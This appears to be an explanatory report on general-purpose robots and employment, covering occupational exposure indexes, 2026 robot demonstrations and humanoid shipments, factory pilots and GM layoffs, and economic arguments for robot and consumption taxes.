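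If a versatile robot also costs $60,000 a year and works as fast as the welder, it can do the five tasks in turn for the same cost. If it works at half that speed, the employer needs two robots, which cost twice as much as the welder but still much less than the five machines.

A large employer can also keep the specialised machines busy by using each one across several workers' jobs. In a factory with five welders, each machine can take over one task from all five, so the same five machines replace five people.

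| Ways to do the work | Yearly cost with one welder's work | Yearly cost with five welders' work |
|---|---|---|
| People | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Five specialised machines | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Versatile robots at a person's speed | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Versatile robots at half speed | $120,000 | $600,000 |

Pricing a separate machine for each task can greatly overstate the cost of automating a varied job in a small workplace. This method makes little difference in a large workplace, because specialised machines can also share the work there.

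Anthropic's figures imply that robots could immediately compete for about 10 per cent of job tasks if versatility lowered the cost of all robot work by 70 per cent. In practice, the savings would vary widely between jobs. A packing robot in a busy warehouse already does one task all day, so versatility would save its owner little. The savings would be largest in jobs such as hotel housekeeping or building maintenance, which consist of many different short tasks. That variety now protects workers by making their jobs expensive to automate.

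The comparison also assumes that a versatile robot can do all five tasks. If it can do only four, the employer still needs a person or another machine for the fifth. Nobody has yet shown that one robot can reliably do most of a varied job at a reasonable speed, and Anthropic's scores aren't enough to tell whether one soon will.

### Measuring promised abilities

Sartor and colleagues assume that general-purpose robots will arrive and ask which jobs they would affect. They used a language model to extract robot abilities from 78 academic, industry and government documents, then condensed the list to 16 capabilities, such as grasping, using tools, moving over terrain, planning a route and physically helping people.

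O\*NET rates how much each occupation relies on 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity, depth perception and written expression. Sartor and colleagues had a second language model rate how closely each robot capability relates to each human ability, which makes 832 pairs. The model rated every pair twenty times, from the perspectives of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector. The researchers instructed it to assume that the robot had the capability and to ignore cost, reliability and regulation.

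Adding up the ratings gives each human ability a score, R, from 0 to 16. Spatial orientation scores highest at 11.75, manual dexterity scores 7.00, and written expression scores lowest at 0.31. An occupation's exposure is then an average over its abilities:

exposure = sum of (R × importance × level) / sum of (importance × level)

Importance is how much an ability matters in a job, and level is how much of that ability the job demands. A job that gave manual dexterity three-quarters of the weight and written expression the rest would score 5.33, while a job with the weights reversed would score 1.98. The researchers then convert each score into its distance from the average of 774 occupations.

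Pile-driver operators rank highest, followed by sewing machine operators and people who sew by hand. Most of the lowest-ranked occupations are university teaching jobs, though the group also includes telemarketers. Among industries, logging and road haulage rank highest and legal services lowest.

Sartor and colleagues also built a much simpler index, which gives each of 19 physical abilities a score of one and every other ability a score of zero. It ranks occupations in almost the same order as their more elaborate index, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical rankings). The elaborate index therefore mostly separates physical jobs from mental ones. Removing any one of its 16 capabilities hardly changes the ranking, but removing all four that involve handling objects moves the average occupation by 11.6 places in a hundred.

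The scores are also more reliable for ranking jobs than for measuring how exposed any job is. A different language model produced almost the same ranking of occupations. Seven people who rated 50 of the pairs also put them in a similar order, but they scored 82 per cent of the pairs higher than the original model did.

### Demonstrations compared with promises

The two studies rank the 774 occupations similarly, with a correlation of 0.78, but some rankings differ because the studies measure different things. Dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists rank high in Sartor and colleagues' index because their work requires precise movement and good vision, but they score close to zero in Anthropic's index because nobody has demonstrated a robot that can do their work. Bank tellers score higher in Anthropic's index, presumably because machines already handle cash.

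| | Anthropic | Sartor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they score | Tasks | Human abilities that the job requires |
| Robots they consider | Those that people have already demonstrated | Those with the capabilities that developers are aiming for |
| Cost | Estimated separately | Ignored |
| Main use | Estimating how much work robots can do now | Ranking jobs by how much capable robots could affect them |

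Sartor and colleagues' ranking also has a correlation of 0.79 with an earlier index based on patents for industrial robots, across a smaller set of 332 occupations. This suggests either that versatile robots would affect much the same jobs as older ones or that all these measures mainly reflect how physical a job is. The second explanation seems more likely, given how well the simple index does. Industrial robots could threaten an assembly worker's job but not a house cleaner's, though both jobs are physical.

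Neither study measures versatility directly. An occupation can score high in Anthropic's study even if each task needs its own machine. Sartor and colleagues treat the 16 capabilities separately, so their index can't represent a task that requires several at once, such as carrying a tray through a crowd while talking to a customer. They suggest repeating the work for different kinds of robot, such as industrial arms and humanoids, which would help show what a more versatile machine adds.

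### Who does the exposed work, and where

Anthropic finds that exposure to robots is higher among men and among people with less schooling or lower pay. Sartor and colleagues find the same pattern by comparing occupations.

| Feature of the occupation | Correlation with exposure to robots |
|---|---|
| Median wage | −0.42 |
| Share of workers who are women | −0.55 |
| Education required | −0.71 |
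| Weight of creative abilities | −0.85 |

The link between exposure and wages is the weakest of these, partly because some physical jobs pay well. Airline pilots, for example, rank fourteenth for exposure because flying demands a strong sense of position and distance. Exposure is only weakly related to race, although it is slightly lower in occupations with more Asian workers.

About 18 per cent of American workers are in industries with high exposure, which the researchers define as more than half a standard deviation above the average for all industries. The share is 7 per cent in the District of Columbia, 12 per cent in New York State, 23 per cent in Indiana, 24 per cent in Kentucky and 31 per cent in Wyoming. If robots spread mainly through these industries, the losses would be concentrated in places that depend on transport, building, mining and manufacturing. Some of those places, such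 as Indiana's car towns, have already been through one wave of automation.

### When software and robots arrive together

Occupations that are more exposed to robots tend to be less exposed to language models. Across 22 broad families of occupations, the two kinds of exposure have a correlation of −0.93. The table shows both for some of these families, with 0 as the average occupation's exposure.

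| Job family | Workers (millions) | Exposure to robots | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 6.3 | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and moving materials | 9.2 | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | 7.6 | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Food preparation and serving | 9.7 | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 7.9 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Healthcare support | 2.1 | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Office and administrative support | 17.4 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
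| Management | 10.5 | −0.92 | 1.01 |
| Legal | 1.3 | −1.43 | 1.39 |

This reversal arises partly because both indexes largely sort jobs by how physical they are. But tests of language models produce a similar order. When experienced workers judged the models' output, the share of tasks completed acceptably without human edits ranged from 12 per cent in construction to 52 per cent in computing and mathematics.

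Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy, such as walking over rubble, and do well at what people find hard, such as algebra. Schaal scored 19,000 tasks on features such as how much unwritten know-how they require and how much data exists to learn from. Management and the sciences ranked as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. But farming and construction are near the top of Sartor and colleagues' robot ranking, so they are protected only as long as robots keep struggling with the physical skills that people find easy.

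The people in these jobs differ too. Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which the workers most exposed to language models were disproportionately female, older and highly educated. Anthropic finds that about 80 per cent of job tasks, by working time, are exposed to either software or robots, so a clerk who retrains for physical work or a warehouse worker who moves to an office job could still be exposed.

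The remaining 20 per cent of working hours is highly interpersonal work or work that requires physical skills robots don't have. The physical work makes up about 12 per cent of all working hours, which leaves roughly 8 per cent for the interpersonal work, assuming that software can't do any of the physical work. A worker who loses a job in the exposed 80 per cent could therefore face a lot of competition for the remaining work.

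Automation will probably affect educated office workers first, through software, because most manual workers are still cheaper than the robots that could replace them. If general-purpose robots became cheap soon afterwards, employers could start using them for physical jobs just as displaced office workers were moving into those jobs.

### From exposure to jobs and wages

Anthropic also compared its scores with the past fifty years of American employment and found that wages and employment fell more in jobs more exposed to robots. This suggests that exposure reflects a real difference between jobs, but it doesn't show that robots caused the declines. Over the same decades, imports and weaker unions hurt many physical jobs held by men without degrees. Driving is highly exposed today, but driverless vehicles are too recent to explain what happened to drivers' pay in the 1980s.

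Other technologies may also have contributed. Liu, Schmidt and Seegmiller (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, measured workers' exposure to new technology over almost two centuries. They found that technological progress in the twentieth century consistently raised demand for occupations with higher pay and more educated workers. Most jobs with high robot exposure scores pay less and employ less educated workers, so they might have declined even without robots.

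Previous attempts to identify vulnerable jobs have a mixed record. Anthropic's earlier study of AI and the labour market cites a well-known estimate that companies could move about a quarter of American jobs abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily. The American government's forecasts for each occupation usually got the direction right, but they were only slightly better than extending past trends.

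One reason is that companies may adopt a technology slowly or never. Sartor and colleagues cite research in which language models could complete about half of the tasks suited to them at least as well as an average person, and other research in which only 11 per cent of large American companies had deeply integrated AI. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) reports that Anthropic found only "limited evidence" of an effect on unemployment when it launched its software exposure index in March 2026. Robots face further obstacles, since somebody has to build, install and maintain each one, and customers or regulators may object.

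Exposure scores are also based on today's occupations, so they can't show whether people or robots will do jobs that don't exist yet.

An exposure score also can't predict wages, because it doesn't distinguish a robot that replaces a worker from one that makes the worker more productive. Care workers get the same score whether their employer uses robots to look after more residents or to cut the night shift.

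## General-purpose robots in laboratories and workplaces

A robot can replace or help a care worker only if it can do some of the worker's tasks reliably. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Epoch AI's February review, Rivière and Denain (2026) tried to establish which tasks robots can do. For each of 14 tasks, they looked for the robot that did it best, whatever its shape, and graded its performance on a five-level scale. They considered only robots that perceive their surroundings and act on their own, which excluded most industrial robots.

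| Level | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Robots have shown single skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in the laboratory | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled places | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
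| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a few places | Carrying a person through a large building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, and it pays | Picking and placing varied goods, underwater inspection |

Of the 14 tasks, all three navigation tasks reach the top two levels, but picking and placing goods is the only one of the 11 tasks mainly involving object handling to do so. Handling objects requires more precision than navigation, since an error of ten centimetres can be harmless when a robot is crossing a room but makes it miss a glass it is trying to pick up.

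The successful picking robots aren't very versatile. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows goods in a warehouse, can handle a book or a bag of sweets at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and signals for help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to the right container. Both robots are task-specific, even though they handle varied goods.

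For laundry, the grade depends heavily on how the task is defined. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent passed the quality check. That is about 2,200 towels a day, or the work of four or five people each folding one a minute for eight hours. But towels are all much the same. Another company, Physical Intelligence, reports 95 per cent success with T-shirts and shorts and 75 per cent with harder items such as jeans. Its robots take at least ten times as long as a person to fold the harder items.

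### Speed and the ability to switch tasks

Robots doing such work are typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain consider this a secondary problem because a robot can work 20 hours a day, but the longer hours make up for only part of the gap. In 20 hours, a robot three times slower than a person does 6.7 hours' worth of human work, and one ten times slower does two. A robot can be at most 2.5 times slower if it is to match a person's eight-hour shift. Speed matters less in a home, because the owner can go out while the robot works.

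The more serious obstacle is transfer, the ability to apply a skill to new objects, places or tasks without extensive retraining. Most demonstrations show a robot that its developers have tuned to one task in one setting. Rivière and Denain therefore advise against assuming transfer unless somebody has shown it. Without transfer, a two-armed robot with a general model is in practice a task-specific machine that probably works slowly.

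Some results suggest that robots can transfer skills to new settings. Physical Intelligence's robots have folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home they had not been in before. They have also tidied bedrooms in new homes after training on data from about 104 other homes, though they often failed on the first attempt.

The Toyota Research Institute took a model trained on many tasks, tuned it to particular ones, and compared it with models trained from scratch on a single task. In 1,800 trials with real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the broadly trained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks. This suggests that broad training is a good way to prepare a model for a particular task, which could make setting up each new task cheaper. It doesn't show that a versatile robot can match a dishwasher at washing dishes, because the single-task models were also software for learning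 robots.

Robots have overcome some obstacles sooner than experts expected. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* is an interview with the designer of a challenge that includes tasks such as unlocking a door with a key and spreading peanut butter. The designer thought these tasks needed a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots did them using only cameras. A person steers the robot through the task hundreds of times, and the developers train a model on the recordings.

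According to Rivière and Denain, most of these tasks took under nine hours of such recordings. At $60 an hour for a technician, that is less than $540 of labour, far below the $5,000 set-up cost assumed for the invented factory's versatile machine. But the robots succeeded in only about 52 per cent of attempts. Much of the cost of a new task may therefore come from raising that rate to the 99 per cent or more that warehouses expect.

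### Results from the second half of 2026

The newest models handle objects better, though unevenly. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a humanoid's whole body, where earlier versions controlled only the upper half. A smaller version can adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's own results, in which the Apollo humanoid picked things up from a shelf in 76 per cent of attempts and from the floor in 46 per cent. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 per cent at screwing one in.

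Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported that success rates rose by 30 to 100 per cent and speed by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the type of task. 周 (2026), in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, reports that success rose from 0 to 93 per cent at closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 per cent at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0 to 52 per cent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These are large gains for one release, though the company chose both the tasks and the older model for comparison. The gain in speed matters less, because a robot that was five times slower than a person would still be almost four times slower after becoming 30 per cent faster.

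Google DeepMind also tried the model at working Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the assembly line needed them. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96 per cent. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site iFeng, notes that the company didn't disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran.

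Whether 96 per cent is good enough depends on the consequences of a failure. If the figure applies to single brackets and the robot moves 200 an hour, it makes eight mistakes an hour, and somebody has to be near enough to correct them. At 99.9 per cent it would make one mistake every five hours, and one person could look after many robots. Errors also accumulate in varied work. A robot that does each step correctly 96 per cent of the time completes ten steps in a row without a mistake about two times in three, and 30 steps less than one time in three.

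General language models have also begun to control robots directly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, tests how well language models operate a simulated Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, in ten household and industrial tasks. Direct control still works poorly for handling objects. Anthropic found that language models do far better when they work through a separate model trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements.

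Anthropic also tried using language models to supervise such a movement model. Overall, the pair did slightly worse than the movement model alone, but the strongest supervisors helped on tasks that the movement model couldn't do by itself. An employer would mainly want a supervisor for unfamiliar tasks, so this could make a robot more versatile without new hardware.

### How many there are, and what they do

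Conventional robots still do nearly all the robot work in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, after factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Outside factories, companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots. The largest group, 117,000, moves goods.

Humanoid robots are far less common than industrial robots. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports about 16,000 installations worldwide in 2025. The firm counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The total is about 54,000, or roughly one humanoid for every 90 industrial robots.

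Few of the 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to factories. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) breaks down the shipments by use. The robot counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, data production and research | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
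| Service and guidance, for example in shops | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while factories were installing about 300,000 industrial robots every six months. Even if each humanoid had replaced one full-time worker, about 4,000 jobs would have been lost worldwide, too few to show up in any national employment statistic.

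The humanoids used for data production create some work, because people steer them through tasks so that developers can record the movements. These jobs are new tasks in the economic sense, but they may be short-lived. If the training succeeds, the robots will need fewer demonstrations and will be able to do the work their operators taught them.

A Chinese industry body's count is much higher, at over 40,000 units shipped from China alone in the same six months (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). Part of the gap may come from what each organisation counts as a humanoid, since some machines sold as humanoids have wheels. The research firm IDC (2026) broadly agrees with Counterpoint on what the robots are used for. In April it put over 85 per cent of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

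Forecasters expect this to change quickly. Counterpoint predicted in its earlier report that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 per cent of humanoids in 2027, about four times the share that factories and warehouses took in early 2026. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, but it shipped only about 9,700 in the first half, and Counterpoint expects only about 50,000 humanoids from all makers combined that year.

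Trade policy could slow adoption in the United States. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the American government has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots. If TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) is right that Chinese makers ship more than 97 per cent of humanoids, a ban would leave American employers with few robots to choose from, probably at higher prices. American workers would then face competition from robots later, and buyers would wait longer for cheaper goods.

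### Humanoids on the factory floor

The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs. This is difficult for a robot because the connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag. CATL claims that its robots are 99 per cent reliable and work at human speed, but it is the only source for both claims. Rivière and Denain repeat them without saying how many robots CATL uses or how many people did the job before. If the claims are right, one robot working two shifts could replace two people at its station. Counterpoint reports that the Chinese robot maker Galbot announced successful tests of its own robot on CATL's lines in March.

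BMW began a pilot with humanoid robots at its Leipzig plant in 2026. The robots, made by the Swedish technology company Hexagon, can carry different tools on their hands and are meant for work on batteries and vehicle components. King (2026), in *BMW Wants To Replace Factory Workers With Human-Shaped Robots*, writes that they are less autonomous than one might presume. BMW's stated goal is to "relieve employees and further improve working conditions", which seems to conflict with King's headline, but both could turn out to be true. A robot that takes over an exhausting job relieves the person who does it now, and the company may later decide not to hire a successor when that person retires.

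AgiBot describes a third case in the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Its robots separate good products from faulty ones, and the company reports a 100 per cent success rate. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later ones took one to two weeks each. At that pace, setting up ten identical workstations one after another would take 26 to 35 weeks, compared with more than three years if each took as long as the first.

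This kind of saving favours large factories because it comes from copying a workstation to repeat the same task. A small manufacturer with many short orders needs to start different tasks quickly. If every new task took four months to set up, a versatile robot would be little use to the firms that Berger and colleagues visited, whose computer-controlled milling machines need only a few hours to switch between jobs.

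At CATL, at AgiBot's customer and at the Mercedes-Benz plants, the reported work is a single task at a prepared station. These cases show that humanoids with general software can do some factory work, but they don't test general-purpose labour. Such a test would require moving one robot between several jobs in the same week and recording its output, the time lost at each switch and the hours of human help. Staffing records from before and after would show whether the robot had replaced anyone.

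Loki Robotics' wheeled cleaning robot may be the nearest thing to such a test. It has carried rubbish bags through a building, used the lift and done some dishwasher loading. The company says the robot has run eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months. It takes about ten times as long as a person to take out rubbish, and many unusual situations required a remote operator.

Remote help can use up much of the labour that a slow robot saves. Suppose ten robots together do the work of one cleaner, and each needs an operator for 5 per cent of the time. Together they need half an operator, so the employer has replaced one cleaner with ten machines and half a job somewhere else, possibly in a country with lower wages. Robots that worked twice as fast would save more labour, because five could do the same work with a quarter of an operator.

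### Robots and layoffs at General Motors

News reports can easily blame robots for job losses that had another cause. In June 2026, General Motors confirmed that it had recently added dozens of collaborative robots, or cobots, to Factory Zero, its electric-car plant in Detroit. Cobots are arms designed to work next to people, and these help attach body panels. GM had just laid off more than 1,000 workers at the plant. Carscoops' *GM Added 50 Robots To A Plant Where It Just Laid Off* quotes James Cotton, president of the plant's union branch, as saying the robots are "taking away jobs from people".

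Carscoops links the layoffs to weak demand for electric cars. GM had cut shifts and stopped production several times. There were also probably too few cobots to have caused most of the job losses. If each of the roughly 50 cobots did the work of three people, as an industrial robot does in Acemoglu and Restrepo's calculation, they would replace about 150 workers. Cobots are probably less productive than industrial robots, since they work at a pace safe for the people beside them.

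The robots could still eliminate jobs later. Suppose that when demand recovers, GM can build as many cars as before by calling back only 850 of every 1,000 people it laid off. The other 150 would have lost their jobs to robots, even though weak demand caused the original layoff. To find out whether the cobots reduce the need for workers, researchers would have to compare hours of work per car at the same level of production before and after the cobots arrived, ideally alongside a similar plant without them. Marick Masters, a professor at Wayne State University, estimates that hours per vehicle have already fallen by 50 to 70 per cent since the 1980s.

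GM says the machines improve safety and ergonomics and keep its operations "flexible and competitive". That may also be true, and it doesn't contradict Cotton. Whatever effect the cobots have will be evidence about task-specific automation.

### What workers have asked for

The United Auto Workers, the union at Factory Zero, has filed grievances over the cobots and raised concerns about people working so close to them. Its current contract with GM has a passage on advanced technologies, but Masters thinks the union will have to address the subject more forcefully. Carscoops expects it to be a major issue in the next contract negotiations, in 2028.

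Nationally, the union is asking for a share of the gains and guarantees that progress won't simply mean fewer jobs. Its president, Shawn Fain, is concerned less with the technology than with who benefits from it, according to a speech reported in Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs*. Carmakers reply that they need automation to compete, particularly with Chinese manufacturers, and that higher productivity protects investment in their factories. The two positions overlap more than the rhetoric suggests, because workers can share in the gains only if their plant stays open.

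Workers could take their share as higher pay or shorter hours. If robots cut the labour needed for each car by 10 per cent and sales stayed the same, a plant with 1,000 people on 40-hour weeks could dismiss 100 of them or keep everyone on 36 hours. If the company paid the same weekly wage for 36 hours, it would save nothing on labour to offset the cost of the robots. A contract would therefore probably have to divide the saving between the company and its workers, and a company under pressure from cheaper rivals would have less to divide.

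Carmakers already plan to go beyond cobots; Hyundai, for example, is sending humanoid robots to the United States, Carscoops reported in January. General-purpose robots would change what a union should ask for. Many German factory workers were protected by moving to other work in the same plant, but a guarantee of other work is worth less if the same robot can soon do the new job too. A right to part of the savings would keep its value for longer, provided it also covered people who no longer worked at the plant.

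## Taxes, public ownership and other ways to share the gains

A union contract can share savings only with the people it covers, but governments can also reach workers at rival firms, people who never got hired and people outside the workforce. The best-known idea is a robot tax, which Bill Gates proposed in 2017 to replace the tax revenue lost when automation eliminates jobs. Economists have mostly been sceptical, though several have found reasons for a small or temporary tax.

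### The case against taxing machines

Suppose again that a robot costing $5 an hour replaces a worker who costs $20, and the worker finds a job that pays $14. The worker loses $6 an hour and other people gain $15. A tax high enough to stop the replacement would prevent the worker's loss, but other people would miss out on the $15. If the government instead allowed the replacement and gave the worker $6 of the gain, nobody would lose and other people would still be $9 an hour better off.

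The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees generalised this reasoning in 1971. They showed that a government with enough other taxes shouldn't tax what firms use in production. Their result holds only if the government can tax different types of worker at different rates even when they earn the same, which income taxes don't do. A displaced welder and a part-time lawyer who each earn $30,000 face the same rates. If the government can't direct help to the welder, a tax that supports welders' pay may be the next best option.

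The case against taxing machines doesn't apply to monopoly profits. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, distinguish the return investors need to supply a machine from any income above it, which economists call a rent. If the only robot maker charges $20 for an hour of robot work that costs $5 to provide, the government can tax the extra $15 without discouraging anyone from making the robot. Rents are hard to identify in practice because a high profit may be the reward for a risky investment.

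### Protecting workers who can't retrain

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020) divides work into routine jobs, which robots can do, and nonroutine jobs, which robots make more productive. In the simplest version of the model, routine workers earn what a robot costs, including tax. If a robot costs $15 an hour before tax, a 5.1 per cent tax raises their wage to about $15.77. The tax lowers nonroutine workers' wages.

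Narrowing this pay gap makes it easier to help people on low incomes. Someone who earns $40 an hour can make $600 a week in 15 hours, while a routine worker who earns $15 an hour needs 40. If the government gives generous support to everyone who earns $600 a week, some well-paid people will cut their hours to qualify. A smaller pay gap makes that less tempting, so the government can give more. A very small robot tax reduces output very little, so its benefit outweighs the loss.

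In the full model, people choose an occupation when they start work and can't change it later. The best policy is to tax robots only until the people who chose routine work before the policy began have stopped working.

| Decade starting | Best robot tax if robot costs fall at the past rate | Best robot tax if they fall as fast as computer prices did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
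| 2038 | 0.6% | 0% |

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro estimate that American taxes on capital after a 2017 reform were equivalent to a robot tax of 1.8 per cent. They estimate that the best robot tax would raise average welfare by the equivalent of a 0.21 per cent increase in everyone's consumption. Older workers in routine jobs would gain up to 2.2 per cent, and older workers in nonroutine jobs would lose a similar amount.

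The tax ends because young people train for nonroutine jobs. The government encourages this by promising little support to future routine workers, but it will be tempted to break that promise once those workers are too old to retrain. If policy doesn't affect which occupations people choose, the best tax is higher and approaches zero only gradually.

General-purpose robots could replace workers in the occupation that had been safe from automation, but that wouldn't necessarily justify a higher robot tax. In this model, the tax works by narrowing the wage gap between people whom robots replace and people whom they help. If robots could replace both groups, a tax would raise both wages by the same percentage and leave the gap unchanged. The tax also has no use in the model once routine work is fully automated, because no routine wages are left to support.

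### A tax based on measured wages

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) calculate the tax from the measured effect of robots on wages at different points in the pay distribution, without dividing workers into types.

Suppose that robots widen pay gaps and the government adjusts income tax so that nobody is better or worse off. People then work slightly less, and the government loses income tax. The robot tax charges buyers for that lost revenue. If everyone faces the same tax rate and responds to pay in the same way, the formula is

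t = τ × (total earnings / spending on robots) × ε / (1 + ε) × g

Here t is the robot tax, τ is the income tax on an extra dollar of earnings, ε measures how strongly hours of work respond to pay, and g measures how strongly pay gaps respond to robots. If g is 0.002, a 1 per cent rise in the number of robots widens pay gaps by 0.002 per cent. Costinot and Werning set ε at 0.5 and estimate that Americans earned 245 times as much as firms spent on robots. With an income tax of 25 per cent and an invented g of 0.002, the robot tax is about 4 per cent.

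Costinot and Werning's working paper *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* uses Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how industrial robots affected American wages to calculate an optimal robot tax. Its main result is 4.28 per cent, and other assumptions give 3.8 to 6.4 per cent. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, MIT's news report on the published version, gives a range of 1 to 3.7 per cent. All these taxes are small. At 4.28 per cent, the tax on a $200,000 Digit robot would be $8,560, or 43 cents an hour if it worked 4,000 hours a year for five years, and few employers would keep a worker to avoid paying that.

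A much larger tax on machines can make sense if the government can't change income tax. In one of Costinot and Werning's simulations, a government that cares only about the poorest people would then tax machines at 126 per cent, compared with 5.4 per cent if it could also reform income tax. But the large tax achieves far less than the reform would.

This method doesn't require displaced workers to find other jobs, but it needs a good estimate of how robots affect wages, and the only estimates available are for industrial robots. The formula gives a tax of zero if robots lower all wages by the same percentage, as a very versatile robot might. Workers could still need help in that case, but the model has no separate group of owners who profit from robots, so it can't show how much owners should transfer to workers.

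### Slowing automation while people move

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) argues that firms automate too fast, and its argument applies even if the government doesn't care about inequality. When a machine displaces workers, their income drops at once and recovers slowly as they retrain and find new jobs. They would like to borrow until then, but banks rarely lend to unemployed people against future wages. An extra $1,000 is therefore worth much more to them now than in ten years. Firms ignore this when they decide how quickly to automate.

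In a version of the model fitted to American data, the best tax on automation starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With this tax, half of the automation is complete after 22 years instead of 16. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of their consumption, while workers in other occupations lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent.

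The government could help displaced workers just as much by topping up their wages, which would cost about $20,000 per worker. Beraja and Zorzi note that the total would far exceed the US budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports.

This result depends heavily on workers having other jobs to move to. The model includes an occupation that machines can't do, and slower automation gives people time to move into it. If a general-purpose robot could soon do that work too, their income might never recover. They would then have no higher future wage to borrow against, and the main reason for slowing automation would disappear. They would need lasting support at any speed of automation.

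### When wages can't fund the government

Governments that rely on taxing wages have less to spend on such support if labour's share of income collapses. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of national income:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + ε × s)

where s is the labour share and ε again measures how strongly hours of work respond to pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of income when the labour share is 60 per cent, but only 9.5 per cent when it is 10 per cent. All American taxes together now raise about 25 per cent. Below a labour share of about 29 per cent, a tax on wages alone couldn't raise that much at any rate.

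Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving towards taxes on consumption. People who live on existing wealth also pay these taxes. If the rate is 25 per cent, someone who spends $100,000 of savings gets $80,000 worth of goods, as if the government had taken a fifth of the savings. Unlike a tax on investment income, a consumption tax with a constant rate doesn't make saving less attractive.

A consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they earn, but equal cash payments can reverse this. If the government added a 25 per cent tax to all prices and paid everyone $10,000 a year, someone who spends $20,000 a year before the tax is added would gain $5,000 overall, and someone who spends $200,000 would lose $40,000.

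Very high consumption taxes encourage evasion and lead people to do more things for themselves instead of paying for them. Korinek and Lockwood therefore see taxes on capital income as a useful supplement. Taxing capital directly would become the main source of revenue only in a more speculative future, in which AI systems use most of the economy's resources and people consume little of the output.

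One proposal would tax the robot services that households buy, such as an hour of cleaning, but not the robots that firms use in production. The distinction is easy to apply to a welding arm, which is used only in production. But a self-employed decorator's general-purpose robot might paint a customer's wall in the morning and cook the family's dinner in the evening, so the tax office would need to know how much of the robot's time went to the business and how much to the household.

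### Public services in a richer economy

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro reject Gates's reason for a robot tax because automation raises total tax revenue in their model. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, agree that revenue rises but find that it may not keep up with what people want from public services. They study the European Union, where governments usually tax labour more heavily than capital. If a government taxes labour income at 40 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent, for example, moving 5 per cent of national income from workers to owners reduces its revenue by 1 per cent of national income.

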